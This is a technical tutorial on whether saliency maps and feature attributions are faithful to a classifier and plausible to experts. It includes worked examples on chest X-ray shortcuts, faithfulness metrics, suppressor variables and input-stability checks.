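# Validity of post hoc explanations: testing whether a saliency map is correct and matches what experts expect

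## Saliency maps and the two parts of validity

A post hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's output that a separate procedure computes after training, without changing the model. For images, it is usually a saliency map, which assigns each pixel an importance value and displays the values as a heatmap over the picture. Developers use these maps to find faults in a model, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led to a recommendation. Both uses require the map to be correct about the model, but people tend to judge a map by whether it looks sensible. A map's validity includes both correctness about the model and agreement with what a knowledgeable person expects to see, and each part needs its own tests.

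### Classifiers and scores

A classifier is a function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the outputs match the labels on a set of examples, such as X-rays with the label "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and the weights are then fixed. One network that Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained on chest X-rays for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* has 6,963,081 weights, and nobody can tell why it gave a particular output by reading them. One approach is to build a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, call that ante hoc explanation. Post hoc explanation keeps the opaque model and uses a second procedure to explain its outputs.

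What the procedure explains is a score, the number the model gives to one possible output. Most classifiers produce two candidates for it. They first compute an unbounded number $S_c$ for each class $c$, the logit, and then turn the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

The choice between logits and probabilities matters because the probability of a class can change when its logit does not. Suppose the logits for "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" are both 2, so each has a probability of 0.5. If a change to the image lowers the second logit to 0, the probability of pneumonia rises to 0.88, although its logit is still 2. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used logits for this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

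Let $f(x)$ be the score a model gives an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$. An attribution method returns $d$ numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, one for each pixel, word or table column. Wang and colleagues point out that there are $d$ unknowns but only one prediction, so infinitely many sets of attributions are possible even if they have to add up to the score. Every method adds an assumption to choose one set.

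### The main methods and their formulas

The gradient is the earliest of the methods for deep networks. Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight is an obvious measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

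A pixel in a colour image has three derivatives, one per channel. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value, which gives one number per pixel but discards the sign, so the map doesn't show whether a pixel is evidence for or against the class.

A model with two features makes the arithmetic visible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, use the general form $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, whose gradient is simply $(w_1, w_2)$. Let $x_1$ be the cloudiness of the lungs and $x_2$ the brightness of the corner of the film where a hospital puts its mark, and let $f(x) = 2x_1 + 0.5x_2$. For a patient with $x = (1, 6)$ the score is 5 and the gradient is $(2, 0.5)$. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value,

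$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

and gives $(2, 3)$. The ranking has flipped. Per unit, cloudiness moves the score four times as much as corner brightness does, yet for this patient the corner contributes more of the 5 points. Both statements are true of the model, and they are different statements.

Gradients have a known blind spot. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the gradient assigns no importance to the only feature there is. Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline $x'$ that stands for absence (a black image, say) and averages the gradient along the straight line between the two:

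$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\cdot \overline{D}_i, \qquad \overline{D}_i = \int_0^1 D_i\big((1-t)\,x' + t\,x\big)\,dt$$

Here $D_i$ is the derivative of the score with respect to feature $i$, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. Its average is one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the score. In general, the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property known as completeness. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps.

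For a linear model the derivative is the same everywhere on the line, so the integral equals $w_i$ and integrated gradients reduces to $(x_i - x'_i)\,w_i$. Adebayo and colleagues print $(x - x') \odot w/2$ (the circle means feature by feature). The one half is an error that comes from an extra copy of the integration variable under the integral. It violates completeness, since with a baseline of zero the toy patient's attributions would be $(1, 1.5)$, which add up to 2.5 instead of 5. The error doesn't change the ranking of the features or undermine their argument, but software that is correct will not match the printed formula. The choice of baseline matters far more. If the reference film is $(0, 4)$ because corners are normally fairly bright, the attributions become $(2, 1)$ and the lungs again have the larger attribution.

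SmoothGrad deals with speckle. It adds random noise $g_n$ to the input $N$ times, computes a map $E$ for each noisy copy and averages:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} E(x + g_n)$$

Adebayo and colleagues use that version. Sarpong and Commey (2026) give a version that averages absolute values in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey with formulas for nearly all the methods here. They show that the signed average of gradients is the exact gradient of a smoothed copy of the model, whereas the average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model. Two programs that use the same name for their method can therefore compute different things.

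Guided backpropagation changes the way the derivatives are calculated. Backpropagation works from the score back to the input, layer by layer. Most image networks contain ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. On the way back, the ordinary procedure lets the signal through a ReLU wherever the unit was active. The guided version adds the condition that the signal itself be positive:

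$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[f^{l} > 0]\;R^{l+1}$$

Here $R$ is the backward signal and $f^l$ is the activation at layer $l$. The resulting maps are sharp, but they are no longer gradients of the score, and Wang and colleagues note that they cannot show negative influence.

Grad-CAM works on the inside of a convolutional network, the kind that slides small filters over an image. Each filter in the last such layer produces a coarse grid of activations, $A^k$. Grad-CAM averages the derivative of the score over the $Z$ cells of each grid, uses the average as that grid's weight, and keeps the positive part of the weighted sum:

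$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Software then enlarges the result to the size of the image. The pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues has a 7 by 7 grid for a 224 by 224 pixel image, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. A grid this coarse can hide details. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, both Grad-CAM and gradient maps of one model highlighted the lower lungs and the margins of the heart, but the finer gradient maps also highlighted monitor wires, tubes and annotations on the film.

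The remaining methods need no derivatives, only the ability to run the model. Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covers a patch $p$ of the image with a baseline value such as grey and records the drop in the score:

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ covered})$$

LIME covers many random combinations of parts and fits a simple model to the results. If $z$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts are present, and $x_z$ the image with the others covered, LIME looks for the linear function $g$ that minimises

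$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g),$$

where $\pi$ gives more weight to images close to the original and $\Omega$ penalises complicated answers. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions.

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players. Let $v(S)$ be the score when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The attribution of feature $i$ is the amount it adds on joining, averaged over every order in which the $d$ features could arrive:

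$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

An exact calculation requires $2^d$ values of $v$, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Programs such as SHAP therefore mostly approximate the result.

All methods that measure contributions agree on a linear model with a baseline of zero, but they disagree once features interact. The table adds a second function, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which Sundararajan and colleagues use to compare their method with Shapley values. The table omits guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM because they are undefined for models without the layers they work on.

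| Method (baseline zero) | $2x_1 + 0.5x_2$ at $(1, 6)$ | $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| SmoothGrad, slight noise | 2, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Gradient times input | 2, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 2, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Occlusion | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |
| LIME, equal weights, no penalty | 2, 3 | ½, ½ |
| Shapley values | 2, 3 | ½, ½ |

None of the entries in the last column is a mistake. The smaller number determines the minimum, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. Removing either number brings the minimum to zero, so occlusion attributes the full drop to each. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring their own answer to Shapley's is somewhat subjective. The differences are large on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction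 was below 0.5. An evaluator needs to know the assumption behind a map to say what would make the map correct.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard names for the two parts of validity, faithfulness and plausibility, come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg concede that there is no standard definition of a model's "reasoning process", so a workable definition of faithfulness is how accurately the explanation represents the model's behaviour. Because a layperson and a radiologist find different things convincing, plausibility in testing means agreement with what a knowledgeable person expects to see.

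Either property can occur without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then justifies each decision of another model. Its justifications will sound right because it learned to imitate explanations that do, but nothing makes them reflect how that model reached its decision. They add that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, which means a determined critic will always find some input on which it is wrong. It is therefore useful to show that a method is faithful enough for a given model and kind of input.

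Researchers have not settled on terms for the two parts of validity. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) lists twelve properties of a good explanation, including correctness, which corresponds to faithfulness, and coherence, which corresponds to plausibility. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) uses "fidelity" and "plausibility", while researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration use four criteria instead of two. Jacovi and Goldberg reserve "fidelity" for how often a simple stand-in model reproduces the original model's decisions, and a paper that reports high fidelity may mean only that the two models usually agree.

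### The hospital's mark

Chest X-rays provide an example in which a saliency map can have one of the two properties without the other. Zech and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on these two sets combined. (AUC is the chance that a random image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random image without; guessing gives 0.5.) A network trained on both sets reached 0.931 on the combined set but only 0.815 on images from Indiana, the third system.

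To test whether the hospital was the cause, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between Mount Sinai and NIH. When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network scored 0.739 on data from those hospitals and 0.732 on data from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 on Indiana. The hospital had become a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a proper reason for it.

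X-ray technicians place a small metal token in the field of view to mark left and right, and its style varies between hospitals. Zech and colleagues published heatmaps that highlight this token. The heatmaps come from a network trained to identify the hospital, though people often describe them as coming from a pneumonia detector. On average, about 36 of the 49 cells in the network's grid were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, so it could also identify the hospital without the token. A pneumonia classifier may rely on the hospital's token, but tests are needed to establish whether a particular one does.

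Suppose for simplicity that such a classifier relies on either the lungs or the mark, and that a map highlights one or the other.

| | Map highlights the lungs | Map highlights the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier relies on the lungs | Faithful and plausible | Neither faithful nor plausible |
| Classifier relies on the mark | Plausible but unfaithful | Faithful but implausible |

Ideally, a saliency map is both faithful and plausible, but a faithful, implausible map is also valuable because it exposes a shortcut before a hospital with different markers uses the classifier. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that their saliency maps often highlighted the left-right markers, so they swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. The scores shifted in the direction the maps suggested, and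 by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size, which showed that the model did rely on the markers.

A map that is neither faithful nor plausible may lead a hospital to reject a sound classifier, though further checks can correct the mistake. A plausible but unfaithful map does the most damage, because the radiologist sees the lungs highlighted, concludes that the classifier reads X-rays as a doctor would, and has no reason to look further. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point with a judge who consults a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A convincing but false explanation of that prediction may be the worst outcome.

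### Why looking is not enough, and what to do in which order

Someone who inspects a map can see which column of the table applies, but not which row, which is the fact about the classifier. Dembinsky and colleagues draw the same grid for a generic image model. In their grid, a heatmap looks sensible when the model and the explanation are both right or both wrong. It looks strange when only one of them is wrong, but the viewer can't tell which. Sundararajan and colleagues met this difficulty when they tried to evaluate their method by experiment, so they turned to axioms.

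More expertise in the subject does not help people judge whether a saliency map is faithful to the model. A radiologist knows where pneumonia appears on a film, but that does not reveal which parts of the film the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a classical filter that traces sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model. Some of the saliency methods they compared also barely react when random numbers replace the model's learned weights.

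A saliency map can help people work better without being correct. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight would be a false account of the model. Researchers still commonly judge maps by eye. Of the 312 papers in Nauta and colleagues' review that introduced a new explanation method between 2014 and 2020, one in three offered only hand-picked examples as evidence.

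Evaluators therefore test the map against the model before comparing it with expert judgment. They first write down what the map is supposed to mean, since a gradient and a Shapley value attach different meanings to the same bright pixel. They then quickly check whether the map holds steady under tiny changes to the input and whether it changes when the model's weights are random. If the map fails either check, they examine the mathematics of the method and can skip the later tests. Otherwise, they delete or restore parts of the input in order of importance and record the score, and they test the method on data where the right answer is known in advance. They compare the map with expert judgment after these tests because a radiologist's approval of the highlighted region supports trust in the classifier only if the classifier uses that region.

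## Stating what the explanation claims

A saliency map is a grid of numbers, which nobody can check without knowing what they are supposed to measure. Suppose a map of a chest X-ray gives its highest values to the lower left lung. One reader concludes that the pneumonia score would fall if someone covered that region. Another concludes that the classifier would give much the same score from that region alone. A third concludes that cloudiness there is a sign of pneumonia, which is a claim about patients rather than the classifier. Any one of these conclusions could be true and the others false without the map looking any different.

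Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanations to statistics such as the mean. An attribution method compresses a function of many inputs into a short list, much as a mean compresses a dataset into one number. They say such a summary has an interpretation only if it makes an intuitive question precise and is clearly linked to that question. Counterfactual explanations meet this condition because they answer "What would need to change to get a different prediction?" Attribution methods mostly do not, because their answers to "Which features are important?" differ too much for the methods to be formal versions of the same question.

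Researchers often test explanations without first stating what the explanations claim. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences. Only 11% formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve, while 56% claimed to have tested faithfulness. The gap is wide, though the percentages are rough because the language model matched the researchers' own answers on 88% of a sample of just 25. A definition in plain words can also be good enough. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44.1% said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation.

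### Three families of claim

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, worked out what each of eight published faithfulness measures assumes an explanation claims. The measures fall into three families, depending on the claim: the attributions predict how the score changes, the marked features are needed for the score, or the marked features are sufficient for it.

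Infidelity belongs to the family about predicting changes. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, alter the input $x$ by subtracting a random vector of changes $I$. The attributions predict that the score will fall by $\sum_i \phi_i I_i$. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\textstyle\sum_i \phi_i I_i - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

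A value of zero is perfect. The formula multiplies each attribution by the size of a change, so it treats attributions as rates per unit, like a gradient. Scoring contributions, such as the output of integrated gradients, requires first dividing each one by the feature's distance from its baseline value.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that classify text. Both apply to a set $R$ of marked features. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the marked features are removed, and a large fall supports the claim that the model needs them:

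$$\text{COMP}(R) = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } R)$$

Sufficiency is the fall when everything else is removed. Here a small fall is good, because it means the marked features can support the score by themselves:

$$\text{SUFF}(R) = f(x) - f(x \text{ with only } R)$$

A saliency map gives every feature a value, so someone has to decide how many features count as selected. DeYoung and colleagues take the $k$ highest, where $k$ is the average number of words that people marked as evidence in the same dataset. They also average scores over selections ranging from the top 1% to the top 50% of the words.

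DeYoung and colleagues ranked words by the gradient and by attention, the weights that some networks compute for each word as they process a text. On five of the seven datasets, the gradient's selections had better comprehensiveness and attention's had better sufficiency, though the differences in sufficiency were only 0.009 to 0.015. Which ranking is more faithful on those five datasets therefore depends on whether the explanation claims that the words are needed or that they suffice. DeYoung and colleagues call the measurement of faithfulness an open question.

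### A reversal worked by hand

A small model shows where such disagreements come from. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ record whether the left and right lungs are cloudy, let $x_3$ record whether the patient has a fever, and let the score be

$$f(x) = 0.6\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.4\,x_3$$

For a patient with all three signs, $x = (1, 1, 1)$ and the score is 1. One explanation marks the left lung and another marks the fever. Removing a feature means setting it to 0.

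| Marked feature | Score without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with it alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lung, $x_1$ | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Fever, $x_3$ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The fever is the better answer by comprehensiveness, but the left lung is better by sufficiency. Removing the left lung leaves the score at 1 because the right lung is cloudy too, yet a cloudy lung alone gives a higher score than a fever alone. The ranking can also reverse for explanations that mark two features. Marking both lungs gives a comprehensiveness of 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.4, while marking the left lung and the fever gives a comprehensiveness of 0.4 and a perfect sufficiency of 0.

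The cause is the redundancy between the lungs. If features are removed the same way for both measures, the sufficiency of a set equals the comprehensiveness of all the features outside it. The two measures can disagree only when features interact. In a model that just adds up separate effects, the more the marked features contribute to a prediction, the less the rest contribute, so both measures always rank explanations in the same order.

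Infidelity can even rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, depending on how the evaluator changes the input. If the changes remove one feature at a time, the score falls by 0, 0 and 0.4. Occlusion assigns the features exactly these values, so its infidelity is 0, while the Shapley values, (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), have an infidelity of 0.06. If the only change removes all three features, the score falls by 1. The Shapley values add up to 1 and now have an infidelity of 0, but the occlusion values add up to 0.4 and have an infidelity of 0.36. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that the gradient has the lowest possible infidelity for tiny changes to single features, occlusion for setting single features to zero, and Shapley values for removing random groups of features with suitable weights. An infidelity score therefore means little unless the evaluator reports which changes were used.

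Shanklin and colleagues constructed a case in which all three measures disagree. Their model has four features and a score of 20, and adding a feature never lowers the score. For comprehensiveness and sufficiency, they count the two features with the highest attributions as marked. For infidelity, they remove one feature at a time.

| Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
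|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The attributions with perfect infidelity scores rank last on both of the other measures. A developer choosing among these explanations could justify any of them by picking the measure that favors it.

### Three choices in every measure

Shanklin and colleagues trace these disagreements to three choices. An evaluator has to choose the comparisons, meaning the altered inputs on which to run the model. The evaluator also needs an assessment, a rule for how well the model's response to each altered input fits the explanation, and an aggregation, a way to combine the assessments into one number. The table adds two more of their eight measures to the three above. (Deletion curves, another of the eight, repeat the comprehensiveness calculation for larger and larger sets.)

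| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Input after each of many changes | Squared gap between predicted and actual change in score | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Input with random sets of features at their baseline values | Actual fall in score, paired with the sum of the set's attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Input without the marked features | Fall in score | None, as there is one comparison |
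| Prediction gap on important features | Input with noise added to the top features | Size of the change in score, up or down | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Input with only the marked features | Fall in score, where less is better | None, as there is one comparison |

The choice of metric matters when a feature is evidence against the output. Suppose a clear patch of lung lowers the pneumonia score, and covering it raises the score by 0.3. Its comprehensiveness is −0.3, which looks like a failure, while the prediction gap counts the same change as 0.3 in the explanation's favour. A gradient map that shows absolute values highlights evidence both for and against the output, so comprehensiveness would penalise it for not making a distinction it isn't meant to make.

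The choice of aggregation matters when the size of the attributions carries meaning. In the lung-and-fever model, doubling the occlusion values from (0, 0, 0.4) to (0, 0, 0.8) leaves their correlation with the actual falls at 1, but raises infidelity from 0 to about 0.05. Correlation is enough for someone who only wants to know which features matter more, but someone who will tell a patient that the fever added 0.4 to the score needs a measure that also detects errors in size, as infidelity does here.

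More careful measurement would not remove these disagreements, because every number in the tables above is exact. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, because it demands an accurate claim about the model's behaviour without specifying which claim. The use of the explanation has to determine that. They apply this to the notices that American lenders send to rejected applicants, where the law and the purpose of the notice determine some of the choices and leave others open.

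Shanklin and colleagues' conclusion is convincing for the measures they analyse, but those measures use only the scores the model gives to different inputs. Someone might hold that an explanation is faithful only if it matches the computation inside the network. Stating the claim more precisely would not resolve that dispute, because it is about what faithfulness means. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and limit their conclusion to attributions and marked features for prediction models.

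### Claims about the model and claims about the data

Every measure so far concerns the model, but people also use explanations to learn about the world, such as which genes affect a disease. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) accept both a model and the structure of its data as proper things to explain, and argue that the best kind of explanation depends on the context.

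Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that attributions that are true to the model can differ from those that are true to the data. To calculate a Shapley value, software has to fill in values for the features that count as absent. If it draws these values without regard to the known ones, the attributions stay true to the model, whereas if it draws values that usually accompany the known ones, they are true to the data.

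Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, without body mass index as an input. Body mass index had an attribution of zero with the model-based filling. With the data-based filling, its attribution was nonzero because it correlates with features the model does use. The nonzero attribution is false as a statement about the model's formula, but reasonable as a statement about which measurements carry information.

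Each version worked better for its own purpose. On data from a lending site, Chen and colleagues replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values, and the predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking was true to the model. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the ranking true to the data identified more of those 40. They think attributions true to the model are best for most applications, where the aim is to explain the model itself.

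### Features that help without being evidence

Some features improve a model's predictions although they are unrelated to what it predicts. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simplified setup, blood glucose is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + \text{noise},$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams and $Y$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise. The noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, so knowing only $C$ is no help in guessing $Y$. Now suppose the test shows 135. After a breakfast with 20 grams of carbohydrate, a healthy patient would average 93 and a diabetic one 133, so diabetes is almost certain. After 120 grams the averages are 133 and 173, and diabetes is very unlikely.

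A good model therefore treats a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, and ordinary Shapley values for $C$ are negative when $C$ is high. The breakfast only explains away part of the glucose reading, but a reader could conclude that it protects against the disease. Statisticians call a feature like $C$ a suppressor variable because it is unrelated to the label but helps a model cancel noise in another feature. Martin and Haufe's Shapley values already fill in missing features from the data, but this does not solve the problem because breakfast and diabetes become dependent once the glucose reading is known.

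Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, define a property that rules out such attributions. A method has the statistical association property if a nonzero attribution $e_j$ for a feature $X_j$ always indicates that the feature is statistically associated with the target $Y$:

$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \text{ and } Y \text{ are not independent}$$

Their simplest counterexample has two features. Let $X_2$ be noise that is independent of $Y$, and let $X_1 = Y - X_2$. The model $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ cancels the noise and recovers $Y$ exactly. When $y = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, $x_1$ is $-2$. The gradient is $(1, 1)$, and gradient times input is $(-2, 3)$. $X_2$ gets the larger value, and $X_1$, the only feature that carries information about $Y$ on its own, gets a negative one. With a baseline of zero, the other methods that measure contributions give the same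 values, as they do on any linear model.

The problem also arises without such a neat cancellation. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) study two features with correlated noise in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. One feature is related to the label, and the other, the suppressor, is not. The best possible classifier gives the suppressor a weight of $-c\,s_1/s_2$ times the weight of the informative feature, where $c$ is the correlation and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative feature and the suppressor. If the correlation is 0.9 and $s_1$ is twice $s_2$, the suppressor's weight is 1.8 times as large as the informative feature's, with the opposite sign. Wilming and colleagues show that most of the common methods they examine give the suppressor some importance.

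Removing features does not reveal the suppressor either. In the two-feature example, setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers the score from 1 to −2, so the comprehensiveness of $x_2$ is 3, compared with −2 for $x_1$. The sufficiency of $x_2$ is −2, compared with 3 for $x_1$, so marking $x_2$ gives the better result on both measures.

### Wrong, or right and over-read?

Haufe and colleagues consider a map like $(-2, 3)$ wrong for its usual purposes. A radiologist who sees importance on an irrelevant feature may reject a sound model. A scientist may pursue a false lead, and a doctor may try to treat something that has no effect on the disease. They argue that anyone who uses attributions in these ways assumes the statistical association property, knowingly or not. They also question whether the model "uses" $X_2$, because if $X_2$ rose by 1 in the real world, $X_1$ would fall by 1 and the output would stay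 the same.

The other reading is that the map is right about the model and people conclude too much from it. The model's formula does contain $x_2$, so if the sensor for $x_2$ broke and reported 0, the output would change from 1 to −2. An engineer who had seen a map without $x_2$ would not know why. Bordt and colleagues describe the same kind of mistake with p-values. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true, but people often mistake even a correctly calculated p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

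The statistical association property is also too strict for features that work together when it is applied to one feature at a time. Suppose a label is 1 when two fair coins land differently and 0 when they match. Each coin alone is independent of the label, so a method with the property must give both coins zero importance, even though together they determine the label. Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary for the purposes they discuss, but one of those purposes is discovering genes that affect a disease only in combination, and a method with the property could miss those genes.

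Newer methods try to remove suppressors without losing such combinations. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, start from a local linear approximation of the model, such as LIME's, and use the training data to find which features vary with its output. In a test problem similar to the coins, their method gave a suppressor almost no importance and kept both features that jointly determine the label. Martin and Haufe instead modify Shapley values to use causal knowledge, which someone has to supply. Their method gives breakfast no importance for diabetes.

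For faithfulness, the second reading is better because $(-2, 3)$ correctly describes how the function combines its inputs. But Haufe and colleagues are right that the map does not justify the conclusions people draw from it about the disease. This difference matters when checking for shortcuts. Suppose two hospitals have equal pneumonia rates, but one has a scanner that makes lungs look cloudier. The hospital's mark does not predict pneumonia by itself, but the classifier can use it to judge how much cloudiness to discount. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that a model that uses a watermark only to suppress noise has not learned a shortcut, and that "correcting" the model may make it worse. Attributions alone cannot distinguish a shortcut from noise suppression. An evaluator can start by checking whether the mark predicts the label in the training data. It is unknown how often suppressors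 distort explanations in practice, and *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) suggests that the frequency may differ considerably between fields.

### Writing the claim down

A team that chooses its claim after the tests can usually find a measure that favours its map, because so many measures are available. Haufe and colleagues recommend starting from what the users need to know, and Moshkovitz and colleagues ask for a precise objective and an experiment that could refute the claim. "The map helps doctors trust the classifier" is too vague to meet either demand. The table shows a testable claim for a map that highlights the hospital's mark.

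| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Use | Decide whether the classifier can move to a hospital with different marks |
| Output | The logit for pneumonia |
| Subject | This trained classifier, not the disease |
| Family of claim | The marked region is needed for the score |
| Comparisons | Fill the marked region with nearby film texture; do the same to random regions of equal size |
| Assessment | Fall in the logit |
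| Aggregation | Mean over 200 films on which the map highlights the mark |
| Refuted if | The mean fall is no larger than for the random regions |

The claim is that on these films, covering the region the map highlights lowers the pneumonia logit more, on average, than covering a random region of the same size. The evaluator should also write down what the claim leaves out. It does not imply that the mark alone would produce a high score, which is a claim about sufficiency, or that the mark is a shortcut rather than a suppressor. Because it concerns an average, it could also hold while the map is wrong about many individual films. If a doctor will rely on the map for one patient at a time, the evaluator should set a minimum share of films on which covering the highlighted region must lower the logit more than covering random regions does.

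## First checks with small input changes and randomized models

Two quick checks can reveal a bad saliency map even when the correct map is unknown. An evaluator can change the input slightly and see whether the map stays nearly the same, or replace the model's weights with random numbers and see whether the map changes. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration include both checks in their evaluations. However, the results are easy to overinterpret, and researchers have argued since 2018 about what the check with random weights shows.

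### Small changes to the input

Suppose a classifier gives a chest X-ray a pneumonia logit of 2.00, and the saliency map highlights the lower left lung. After an evaluator adds noise too faint to see, the logit is 2.01, but the map highlights the right shoulder. A doctor would draw different conclusions from the two maps, although the image and the decision are practically the same.

A common measure of instability is the largest change in the map within a small distance $r$ of the input, which Yeh and colleagues use alongside infidelity:

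$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le r} \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|$$

Software estimates the maximum by trying random changes, so it can miss the worst ones. Adebayo and colleagues cite two earlier groups who deliberately manipulated saliency maps. The evaluator should also record the model's score for every change. If the score changes a lot, the new map may be correct for the new output, so the changes that matter are those that barely affect the score.

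A saliency map may be stable under small input changes but worthless as an explanation. An edge detector's output is very stable because faint noise barely affects the sharp transitions it traces, and a map that highlights the center of every image is perfectly stable, but neither uses the model. An evaluator who picks the most stable of several methods may be picking the one that depends least on the classifier.

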